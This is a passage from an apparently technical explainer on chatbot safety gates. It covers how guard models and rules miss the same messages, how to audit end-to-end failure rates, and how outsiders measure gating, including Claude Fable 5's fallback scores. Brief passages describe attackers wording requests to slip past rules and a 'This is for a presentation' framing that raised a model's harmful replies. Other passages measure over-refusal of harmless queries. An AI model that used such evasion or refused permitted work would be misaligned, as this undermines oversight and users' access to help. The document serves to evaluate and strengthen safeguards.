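Some programmers had made the same mistake. For example, the programs had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these. The programmers also gave similar answers about which parts of the task were hardest. Knight and Leveson offer several hypotheses, including that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

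Critics blamed the result on poor programming methods. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA study with 20 programs had reached the same conclusion. They had also found that quite different mistakes, in unrelated parts of two programs, could make both fail on the same input. Two gates may therefore miss the same message for different reasons, and comparing their designs would not reveal the shared failure.

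Redundancy still helped. A majority vote of three programs failed about 40 times per million tests on average, compared with 700 for one program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once per million tests.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically how shared difficulty has this effect. Their argument also works for gates. For each risky message, let d be the share of all the gates developers might build that would miss it. Two gates chosen at random both miss that message with probability d². Averaged over all risky messages, this gives

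joint miss rate = (average of d)² + variance of d

The first term is what the joint miss rate would be if the stages failed independently. The variance is zero only if every message is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes joint misses more common than that.

Suppose that four-fifths of the charity's risky messages are plainly worded and any gate misses 2% of them. The other fifth are in a simple code, and any gate misses 42% of those. Each gate then misses 10% overall. If two gates' misses were independent across all risky messages, both gates would miss 1% of them. If the misses are independent only within each group, both gates miss 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42², or 3.6%. By Yang's measure, the two gates then count as 1.45 layers, which is within the range for pairs of language-model judges. This can happen even if the gates share no data, code or design.

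The result changes if different methods tend to miss different messages. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a later model that allows for this, in which a system that mixes methods need not do worse than independence predicts. If the charity's second gate were a set of rules that detects the code, it might miss only 2% of the coded messages but 12% of the plain ones, which is also 10% overall. The joint miss rate would then be 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.42 × 0.02, or 0.36%, about a third of what independence predicts.

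### How much difficulty explains

The reason both gates miss the same messages matters when an operator is choosing what to add. If a message is hard for every method, another gate is unlikely to catch it, but if it is hard only for language models, a gate that doesn't use one might. The operator doesn't need to know the reason to count how many messages get past both gates.

The studies disagree about how much of the overlap comes from shared difficulty, partly because they measure difficulty differently. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured it by how often each harmful request succeeded against the unprotected model. Controlling for this rate reduced the average correlation between safeguards, excluding the guard model, from 0.585 to 0.171, or by 71%. On Llama 2 the reduction was only 34%.

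Yang measured each action's difficulty by counting how many of the other gates missed it. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which gates Yang included and how Yang counted referrals. Yang concludes that the data are insufficient to determine the figure. Yang also tested whether the judges shared a blind spot for disguised commands, but two judges missed these together less often than other commands.

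Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that difficulty played a much smaller role. Nine language models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Kohli measured each pair's difficulty by how much 100 people had disagreed about it. In the main test, the models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Difficulty explained 6.8% of this gap, or 13.5% when measured on a finer scale.

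Kohli's measure probably misses some of the relevant difficulty, because a question can be easy for people but hard for language models. This difficulty would count as shared in Yang's study but not in Kohli's. It is also the kind that a different sort of gate is most likely to overcome.

Additional judges also added little to Kohli's panel. The average correlation between the nine models' errors was 0.39, so by a standard formula they were worth about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The task was not safety classification, and a majority vote differs from a stack in which any gate may block, but a unanimous "safe" from several guard models may deserve similar caution.

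### Mixing kinds of gate

A designer who already has a guard model should probably add something other than a second language model. Yang's results support using rules, provided that the risk has a form that rules can recognise. At the charity, a rule that scans the draft reply for calorie figures is a good candidate, unlike rules that try to recognise every request for diet advice, because the scan does not depend on how the user phrased the question.

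GOV.UK Chat's checks may miss the same cases, since one language model did the routing, writing and checking in the 2025 test. Yang's results suggest that such checks protect less than the same number of independent ones would, although the model had different instructions for each task and nobody has published how often the checks fail together. The system's regular expressions work differently, but they searched only for personal data, so they could not catch what the model missed on other subjects.

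To compare candidates for an additional stage, the designer should count how many of the existing guard model's misses each one catches. Suppose the guard model misses 40 of 400 risky messages. One candidate catches 360 of the 400 but only 10 of the 40 misses, while another catches 120 of the 400 but 20 of the misses. If both add the same number of false alarms, the second candidate is the better addition, even though it catches far fewer risky messages on its own.

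A gate that works differently may also raise different false alarms, so adding it for extra protection can also mean that more harmless messages get a template. The designer therefore has to test the assembled system on both harmless and risky messages. Alotaibi and Ahmed's predictions from separate tests underestimated false refusals and, once the guard model was removed, successful attacks as well.

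Mixing methods offers the least assurance against an attacker who studies the gates. An attacker who knows the rules can word a request so that none of them matches, leaving only the guard model to fool. Rules and judges had a low correlation in Yang's data, but nobody had designed the actions in that data to get past both.

Even without an attacker, the benefit of using several stages is hard to predict. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the research on redundant software in *Modelling software design diversity* and found clear evidence that diverse versions together are more reliable than a single one, but no agreement on how much more reliable.

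## Auditing the whole system on real conversations

The end-to-end failure rate is how often the whole system gives users a harmful or inadequate result. An operator cannot calculate it by multiplying the scores of the separate stages, because stages can miss the same cases and a correct flag can still lead to the wrong template. Attacking the assembled stack, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did, avoids these problems, but people who want help do not write like an automated attack, so somebody has to read the responses real users received to learn how often the system fails them.

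The rate also depends on which cases the operator counts. Suppose 1% of the eating disorders charity's conversations involve risk, and the system fails in a tenth of those. The failure rate is then 10% per at-risk conversation but only 0.1% per conversation:

failures per conversation = share of conversations at risk × failures per at-risk conversation

The share of conversations that are at-risk depends on who uses the chatbot. A homework assistant with no safeguards could have a lower failure rate per conversation than a well-protected crisis service, so the failure rate per at-risk conversation better measures the safeguards.

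### The steps of an audit

The operator should write down what counts as a failure before anyone reads a conversation, because a definition chosen afterwards can exclude the awkward cases. The charity might count any calorie target given to someone who has described an eating disorder, and any suicidal message that doesn't get a crisis number in response. The definition should also cover missing replies. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in mental health conversations with adolescents, records a failure when the chatbot had to act but sent no reply.

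The sample should include both conversations that the gate passed, which contain the misses, and conversations that it flagged, which contain the false alarms and the unhelpful templates. Conversations should be drawn at random within each group. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), an author relabelled a tenth of each set of items to check an automated judge. In one set, five of the seven true positives were among the first 22 rows, so the part that the author checked contained far more positives than a random draw would have. Agreement between the author and the judge on that part is therefore weak evidence that they would agree on the rest.

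Experts then label what the user received, without knowing whether the gate flagged the conversation. They should read the logged reply, not a new one, because a model's replies vary from run to run. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 runs on only 92.5% of prompts. At least two experts should label each conversation, since even trained clinicians disagree. For *SAFE-Teen*, three clinicians rated conversations independently after two practice rounds. Their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, partly because they differed on when a criterion applied.

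For each failure, the operator uses the logs to find every stage that could have prevented it. A safeguard can also cause a failure. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested a system in which one language model answered cardiology questions, another checked each claim against official guidelines, and the software then rewrote the claims that failed. Few errors remained in the final answers, but the rewriting had introduced 35% of them. An audit that recorded only whether the checker caught each error would have missed the errors introduced by rewriting.

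The operator repeats the audit after every change to a gate, a template or the language model. Before release, engineers can replay earlier failures through the new version several times, to allow for variation between runs. But a replay is realistic only until the new version's reply differs from the old one, because the user's next message was a response to the old reply. So the operator still needs a fresh sample of real conversations after release.

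### The audit of Ash

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, January 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. The users had agreed to the use of their data. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot.

Ash's gate runs alongside the conversational model. An embedding classifier screens the user's messages with high recall, and a slower language model checks the messages it flags. If the second model confirms a risk of suicide or self-harm, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns. The conversational model keeps answering and can give a crisis number even when the gate flags nothing, so this is closer to a soft gate than a hard one. The researchers counted a failure when a conversation contained suicide or self-harm risk and neither the banner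 nor the conversational model gave the user crisis resources.

Half the conversations were drawn at random from September 2025 and half from December. A language-model judge assessed each conversation four times. Two clinical psychologists then read the ones the judge had flagged and the gate had not, and a third settled the few disagreements.

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
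| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge's flags needed for review | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also flagged by the gate, so not reviewed | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| No risk found | 231 | 33 | 264 |
| Risk present, model gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| Risk present, no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

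The gate missed 80 conversations that contained real risk, and the conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of them. If all 456 unreviewed conversations also involved risk, the total was 536. The gate alone then missed 15%, but the whole system failed in only 0.56%. In the terms of the formula for dependent stages,

end-to-end failure rate = 80/536 × 3/80 = 3/536 = 0.56%

The second factor, 3/80 or 3.75%, is the model's failure rate on the conversations that got past the gate. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.8% to 10.6%, because there were only three failures.

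In one of the rescued conversations, a user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for things like self-harm scars and colours for degrees of danger, with red for "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in the code, the gate found nothing explicit to flag, but the conversational model recognised the code and gave crisis resources.

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the only sign was the letters "SH" in the user's last message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash calmed the user's urge to self-harm but again gave no number, and the user later left a grateful comment.

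The same three failures can produce very different rates:

| Compared with | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
| The 800 that the judge flagged | 0.38% |
| At most 536 at-risk conversations | at least 0.56% |
| The 80 that the gate missed | 3.75% |

Stamatis and colleagues report the first two figures. The 800 conversations include 264 in which the psychologists found no risk, and removing those gives the third figure. It is a minimum for the cases the audit found, because some of the 456 unreviewed conversations may also have been harmless.

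The lack of failures in December is weak evidence that Ash improved, because the researchers reviewed a September conversation if the judge flagged it once in four attempts, but a December one only if it did so three times. A fair comparison needs the same rule in both months. The choice of rule can make a large difference. In the cardiology system, Masimov and colleagues found that a single run caught 36% to 41% of the true errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%.

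Stamatis and colleagues also conclude that test sets gave much higher failure rates than real use, but the two kinds of rate measure different things. The researchers ran the test sets on the conversational model without its gate, and mostly counted harmful or overly direct answers to prompts about dangerous subjects. The audit covered the complete system and counted missing crisis resources in conversations that were mostly harmless. On prompts about eating disorders, the model alone gave harmful replies 8.4% of the time, and 18% after the user added, "This is for a presentation." The audit did not cover eating disorders, so it does not show how often real users get harmful replies on that subject.

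### What the automated judge leaves out

The psychologists never saw risky conversations that both the gate and the judge passed, so the failure rate is a lower bound, as Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge. The gate and the judge both use language models, and Yang's study of agent actions found that such models tend to miss the same cases.

The judge's instructions may have made it too lenient. They open with a warning that false alarms are "deeply harmful" because they distress users and damage trust. That warning makes sense for a gate, but no user sees the flags in an audit, and a false alarm only takes up a psychologist's time. The published prompt also describes the conversation as one the gate did not flag, although the researchers ran the judge on flagged conversations too. The prompt should have left out the gate's verdict, since the judge was meant to check the gate.

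Reviewing only the cases that an automated judge flags can improve an audit's precision but not its recall. In *TherapyGym* (2026), experts and an automated judge both assessed therapy chatbots for failures in handling self-harm or harm to others. The judge flagged 21 of the 26 failures that the experts identified, along with 31 cases in which they found none. Psychologists who read only the flagged cases would have corrected the 31 false alarms but missed the other five failures.

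The remedy is to read some of what the judge passed. Masimov and colleagues had a doctor review 100 claims that their checker had accepted, without telling the doctor the checker's verdict. From this review, they estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%.

An operator can combine the two kinds of review by sampling some groups more heavily than others and then scaling up the results. The table shows an example with invented counts for 100,000 conversations with the charity's chatbot.

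| Group | Conversations | Read by experts | Failures found | Estimated failures in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate flagged | 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 40 |
| Gate passed, judge flagged | 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 20 |
| Both passed | 95,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 60 failures. Most of the uncertainty comes from the last group, the conversations that looked safe to both classifiers. Each conversation read in that group stands for 95, so finding one failure there would have raised the estimate to 155. The readers found none, but the group could still contain as many as 285 failures, by a calculation explained below. An audit of flagged cases would leave this group out.

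A revised version of *Beyond Simulations* adds a check of this kind. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had classified them, and found no failures.

### How much a result of zero can prove

Suppose that the true failure rate is p and that conversations fail independently of each other. The chance that n conversations contain no failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

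(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, a sample of n conversations would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For the 600 Ash conversations, the limit is 3/600, or 0.5%. At that rate, 20,000 conversations would include 100 failures, while the judge-led review found three. For the last group in the charity's table, the limit is 3/1,000, or 285 of 95,000 conversations.

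When a study finds no harm, the guidance for medical researchers in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a doctor watched live as each of 100 patients talked to AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, and no conversation had to stop for safety reasons. This monitoring was thorough, but with only 100 patients, the true rate of such stops could be as high as 3%. The judge-led audit of Ash covered 200 times as many conversations but used a much less thorough method of finding failures.

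The random sample of Ash conversations also has a problem that its size conceals. Only six of the 600 involved risk. The other 594 could hardly have produced a failure, because a user who is not at risk does not need crisis resources. The evidence about how Ash handles people at risk is therefore six successes out of six. The exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 54% to 100%, so the failure rate per at-risk conversation could be as high as 46%:

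1 − 0.025^(1/6) = 0.46

This calculation uses 0.025 because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end. The rule of three approximates a one-sided limit, which is 39% here. The rule would give 50%, but it is inaccurate for samples smaller than about 30.

The model rescued 77 of the 80 gate misses, so a failure rate near 46% is implausible. But the judge could recognise those 80 cases, and the model may do worse on more obscure ones. Only the audit's random sample could have revealed those, and it was too small.

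The sample casts some doubt on the gate's estimated miss rate of 15%. If 1% of conversations involve risk, as in the sample, then 20,000 contain about 200 at-risk ones, not the 536 implied by that estimate. The 80 known misses would be 40% of those 200. Six cases allow only a rough estimate, and the reviewers may have defined risk differently, but the gate probably missed more than 15%.

The next table shows how many conversations an operator needs to put a useful upper limit on the failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same sample sizes for limits of 1% and 0.1% when the sample contains no failures. The last column assumes that 1% of conversations involve risk.

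| Upper limit on failures per at-risk conversation | At-risk conversations needed, no failures | At-risk conversations needed, one failure | Random conversations to read, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 2,900 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 299,500 |

Establishing a limit of 1% would take one reader about 2,500 hours at five minutes per conversation. Few operators can spare that much time, so they use a judge to find at-risk conversations. A sensible compromise is to flag conversations with several different detectors, including a plain keyword list, and to spend the remaining hours reading a random sample of the rest. The operator should report the two results separately, because a tight limit for the flagged conversations does not apply to the others.

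All these limits assume independent conversations, but one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. Kaur uses a standard correction for this, which divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of items in a cluster and ρ the correlation between them. If each user contributed ten conversations and ρ were 0.1, the divisor would be 1.9, and 600 conversations would count as about 316. The limit would then rise from 0.5% to nearly 1%. Kaur notes that putting the corrected size into these formulas is only an approximation. Sampling one conversation per user avoids the problem, but it gives less weight to people who use the chatbot every day, some of whom may be those most at risk.

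Even a low limit can allow many failures in a busy service. With a million conversations a month, a failure rate of 0.015% means 150 failures, and 0.5% means 5,000.

### What counts as a failure

The numbers so far take the definition of failure as given. In practice, the definition can change the result more than any improvement to the gate. Suppose that experts review 200 at-risk conversations from the charity's chatbot:

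- 120 users received a suitable template, and another eight received a good answer from the language model.
- 30 received a template that did not fit, such as advice on regular meals in reply to a suicidal message.
- 24 reached a member of staff within minutes.
- 16 were referred to staff at night, when nobody was on duty.
- Two received a harmful answer from the model.

| What the charity counts as a failure | Failures | Rate |
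|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 2 | 1% |
| Harmful answers and unanswered referrals | 18 | 9% |
| Harmful answers, unanswered referrals and unsuitable templates | 48 | 24% |

All three rates describe the same conversations. The charity could truthfully publish the first, but only the third measures how many people went without suitable help. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recalculates its failure rates under a strict, a medium and a broad definition, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the definition.

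An audit should count a referral to a person as a success only if that person responds in time, so it needs the staff's records as well as the chatbot's logs.

It is harder to tell whether a template helped. The audit of Ash counted any crisis resources as a success, including the banner, whatever the conversational model wrote beneath it, so a harmful reply below a banner would not have counted as a failure. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for a crisis. The chatbot should assess the danger, calm the situation, recommend emergency services and ask for a human to be consulted. A hotline number alone would meet at most one of these four requirements. The Ash conversation that calmed an urge to self-harm met the second, but it failed the audit because it lacked a number.

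A graded scale preserves such differences. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) rated chatbots' replies to people in crisis from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). All five models tested relied on formulaic replies and often misread the user's situation. A yes-or-no check for a hotline number would have passed many such replies.

But finer judgements are also less reliable, especially when a language model makes them. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), an automated judge separated conversations chosen to be clearly high-risk or low-risk almost perfectly. However, its ratings of concerning behaviour in individual exchanges had a correlation of only 0.49 with those of 27 clinicians. An operator could use an automated judge to find the worst conversations but should have clinicians decide whether a reply was good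 enough.

The measured failure rate also depends on whether an audit counts prompts, conversations or individual responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 2, which produced a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the published figures give only the rate per prompt, not how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters too. A chatbot audit has the same problem if it counts a conversation of 30 replies as one case, whether one reply was harmful or ten.

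Finally, the logs must record which model wrote each answer. For *PresenceBench* (2026), people rated 360 safety cases from several language models and found 13 failures, or 3.6%. The failures were concentrated in one model, DeepSeek, so the average describes none of the models well. When a chatbot uses a fallback model, as Claude Fable 5 does, auditors whose logs name only the model the user selected would attribute the fallback model's mistakes to the main one. The logs should also include the versions of the gate, threshold, prompt and templates. Otherwise, an operator who changes one of these partway through the month will get a monthly failure rate that applies to neither version.

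### The cost to harmless users

An audit that counts only failures to protect people will always make a stricter gate look better. The audit of Ash covered only misses, and Stamatis and colleagues recommend measuring false alarms in future. They expect false alarms to do less harm in Ash than in clinical care, where a mistaken judgement can put somebody in hospital. A false alarm in Ash adds a banner to a conversation that otherwise continues, but with a hard gate the user also loses the answer.

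The charity can estimate the false-alarm rate from the flagged conversations in its sample. Suppose that experts judge 240 of the 400 to be harmless, which scales up to 2,400 of the 4,000 flagged conversations. If about 98,000 of the 100,000 conversations are harmless, the false-alarm rate is 2.4%. The experts should also record what each of these users did next, because a false alarm does more harm if the user leaves, and perhaps never comes back, than if they spend a minute rewording the question and get an answer.

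False-alarm rates from test sets are a poor substitute for rates measured on real conversations. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of safeguards for medical chatbots, tested classifiers based on Claude Sonnet and GPT-4.1 mini, which flagged 16% and 45% of harmless queries, respectively. The queries came from XSTest, a collection meant to provoke unnecessary refusals, so both rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary patients. A clinic would need its own logs to measure the difference.

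An acceptable average false-alarm rate can hide very poor service for some people. Suppose that 9,000 of the charity's harmless messages are in English and 500 in Bengali, and that the gate flags and answers with a template 3% of the English ones and 40% of the Bengali ones. The overall false-alarm rate is still only 4.9% (470 of 9,500 messages). Such a gap is plausible, because the smaller HaloGuard model often flags safe prompts in Indic and Southeast Asian languages.

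Such checks are rare in published work. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) examined 49 studies that used language models as judges in healthcare. Only one tested for bias by race, gender or socioeconomic status, and 36 reported no bias tests at all. If a judge is less accurate for one group of users, an audit that relies on it will misstate that group's error rates without any sign of a problem.

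A random sample is usually too small to reveal these differences. If 5% of 600 audited conversations are in Bengali, that is only 30 conversations. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials, so even if 30 harmless conversations produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be 10%. The operator has to sample extra conversations from smaller groups, then give them less weight when calculating the overall rate. The experts who label these conversations should be able to read the language, because a translation can lose the indirect phrases that people use for self-harm.

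Language is the easiest characteristic to check because it appears in the text. An anonymous service may know nothing about its users' age, ethnicity or disability. The charity could ask users to volunteer this information at the end of a chat, but it would miss those who left after an unhelpful template. It could instead recruit people from different groups to try the chatbot with their own questions, which would reveal false alarms but not how often they occur in real use.

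An audit needs to count each group's misses as well as its false alarms. If the charity raised the threshold for Bengali messages until the gate flagged only 3% of the harmless ones, the gate might also pass most of the risky ones.

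## What outsiders can test

Researchers, customers and regulators can send a chatbot messages and read its replies, but they rarely have its logs, so they often can't see the gate's score, the rule that fired or which model answered. Suppose a researcher asks the eating disorders charity's chatbot how hospitals refeed starved patients, and it replies that it cannot help. Any stage could have caused the refusal, and each fault needs a different repair, but the researcher can't tell from the reply which stage was responsible.

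Templated replies are the easiest kind of gating to detect from outside. If ten different questions get the same four sentences, a gate almost certainly sent them. A soft gate or an unannounced fallback produces no such repetition. With the safeguard that Anthropic at first hid in Claude Fable 5, testers would have seen only somewhat worse answers.

### Matched questions

Outsiders can learn more by sending questions that differ in only one respect, such as language or phrasing. For example, a researcher could write 100 harmless questions about eating disorders, have a native speaker translate them into Bengali, and send each version to the charity's chatbot in a new conversation.

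| | Bengali version answered | Bengali version got the template |
|---|---|---|
| English version answered | 59 | 38 |
| English version got the template | 1 | 2 |

The 61 questions with the same outcome in both languages are not evidence of a difference between the languages. If language had no effect, the difference in each of the other 39 would be equally likely to go in either direction, and chance would produce a split as uneven as 38 to 1 less than once in a billion tests. The researcher can therefore be confident that the chatbot treats the two languages differently, without knowing anything about its design.

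The test can't show why the results differ between languages. The charity may have set a lower threshold for Bengali, or the classifier may have been trained on too little Bengali. The test also can't show how often Bengali speakers get the template in real use, because the researcher chose the questions. Consistent results across languages don't prove that the gate works well, since a gate that flagged every question in both languages would pass this test.

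Repeating each question helps separate a stable difference from random variation in the replies, but in some systems earlier results can affect later ones. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the developer documentation for Fable 5, describes "sticky routing". After a conversation falls back to another model, later requests in it can skip Fable 5 and go straight to that model for about an hour. A tester who counted those replies as fresh decisions would overestimate how often the gate fires. Anthropic's classifiers also read a user's stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, so two testers can send the same question and get different results.

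### How chatbots deflect election questions

Outsiders had an early chance to run such tests on election questions, because some companies had their chatbots deflect them. In 2024 AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, sent election questions in several languages to Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Gemini deflected 98% of them and Copilot about half. Copilot deflected 90% of the English questions about the European Parliament elections but only 28% of the German ones. AI Forensics also found that Gemini's programming interface lacked the election safeguards used on its website.

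The gap between English and German is strong evidence of inconsistent gating, but it does not establish which group of voters got better service, because some of the answers German speakers received may have been wrong. In another 2024 study, by the AI Democracy Projects, election officials and other experts rated five language models' answers to voters' questions and judged about half of the answers inaccurate. But the testers used programming interfaces, so their results may not match what people saw in the consumer apps, where a gate might have stopped some of the questions.

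In October 2025, shortly before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers. More than half the time, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, whatever views the test voter held. The authority urged the companies to stop their chatbots from giving such advice, in effect asking for a gate. All these results apply only to the versions tested. An operator can change a gate overnight, so a regulator would have to repeat the tests before each election.

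### The scores of Claude Fable 5

The gate in front of Claude Fable 5 made it hard for outsiders to measure even the model's abilities. The testing company Vals AI tested the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the optional fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 enabled. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second. When Vals AI counted the refused questions as failures instead, the score fell to 55.56% and the rank to 94th.

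The gate was on for both scores. The 37.6-point difference between them is the share of questions that Fable 5's classifiers stopped and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Opus 4.8 therefore gave about two-fifths of the correct answers that put Fable 5 in second place. The classifiers must have stopped between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions, so Fable 5 answered between 89% and 100% of the rest correctly. These scores don't show how it would have done on the questions it never received.

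A tester can treat flagged questions in four ways, and each produces a score with a different meaning.

| Treatment of flagged questions | What the score describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Count the fallback model's answers | The service with fallback switched on | Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, 93.18% |
| Count them as failures | The service without fallback, the default for software developers | Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, 55.56% |
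| Leave them out | The model on tasks that its gate permits | Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, 22.8% |
| Run the same model without the gate | The model's own ability | Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 60.9% |

A customer choosing a chatbot needs one of the first two scores, depending on how they will connect to it. Judging how dangerous the model would be if its gate failed requires the last score, which outsiders could not measure for Fable 5 because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 publicly.

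An average over many subjects can hide the effect of refusals. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's main index by only 0.22 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of its questions set off the gate. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, included the fallback answers, which made up about 8% of the tasks in its index, and Fable 5 ranked first with a score of 64.9.

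### Why diverted tasks may score lower

Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, separated the tasks Fable 5 handled alone from those the safeguards diverted partly or wholly to Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 22.8% for the first group and 17.6% for the second. The gate may not account for all of this 5.2-point difference, because the tasks it diverted looked like biology or cybersecurity and might have been harder for any model.

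Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 suggest that the diverted tasks were not harder. It apparently scored 23.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 24.0% on all tasks, so it must have done at least as well on the diverted ones. The weaker fallback model, or the switch partway through a task, is therefore a more likely explanation than difficulty. A direct test would run Fable 5 without its gate on the diverted tasks, which no outsider could do.

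Chance is another possible explanation. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* lists 147 public tasks. If the June test used a similar number and the gate diverted the reported 35%, about 51 tasks were diverted, and nine passes would give a pass rate of 17.6%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 8% to 31%, which includes the 22.8% pass rate for the other tasks. The two pass rates are also hard to reconcile with the reported overall rate of 22.0%. With 35% of tasks diverted, they would average 21.0%, and an average of 22.0% would require only about 15% of tasks to be diverted. The evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.

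Vals AI published enough detail about Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, to separate the tasks that a fallback model helped with. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the scores with those tasks counted normally and with them counted as failures. The numbers of passes below are calculated from those scores. SRE Bench tests how well models keep computer systems running.

| Test | Tasks with fallback | Passed with fallback | Passed by Fable 5.1 alone |
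|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 16 of 23 (70%) | 211 of 244 (86%) |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 32 of 195 (16%) | 28 of 67 (42%) |

Fable 5.1's official score on SRE Bench, 22.90%, therefore mostly measures how well other models finish its work. If the fallback tasks count as failures, the score is 10.69%. The 42% in the last column is a poor estimate of how Fable 5.1 would do on the whole test, because it comes from the quarter of tasks that did not trigger the classifiers.

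How often a gate intervenes depends on whether one counts attempts or turns. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a test in which the model had to rebuild computer programs, some of them very large. A fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of attempts, but it completed under 1% of all turns.

The subject of a request also does not reliably predict whether the gate will stop it. Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all the cybersecurity questions it gave Fable 5, but Endor Labs, a security company, saw none on 200 tasks that involved repairing vulnerabilities. The classifiers may have treated repair as harmless, or the two tests may have differed in some other way that outsiders cannot see from the replies.

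LatchBio found that on most of its biology benchmarks, more than half of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. By then it had typically run four commands, and in 40% of these cases it had opened a file of biological data. LatchBio infers that the model was reading the task's raw data before the block. A test that sent only the opening questions would have missed many of these refusals.

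### The same model with and without its gate

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them avoids the problem of unequal tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 science and engineering tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. If the errors are independent, the 5.1-point difference is about twice its standard error and is probably real. The gap between the previous pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, was about three points.

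The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and computational biology. As paddo points out, none of these is cybersecurity, so the lost points look like the result of false alarms. The classifiers that customers now face may lower scores less, since the footnote refers to "earlier" safeguards.

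Outsiders can make a similar comparison when an operator changes the gate but keeps the model. Mercor, a company that tests AI systems, ran Fable 5 before its suspension in June and again after Anthropic brought it back with an extra cybersecurity classifier. On one software engineering test, the score fell by about ten points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involved diagnosing faults from system records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On a test of other professional work, the model solved 246 of 480 tasks before the change and 243 after. These results give a rough idea of how much the extra false alarms affected debugging. Anthropic had published no figure for this.

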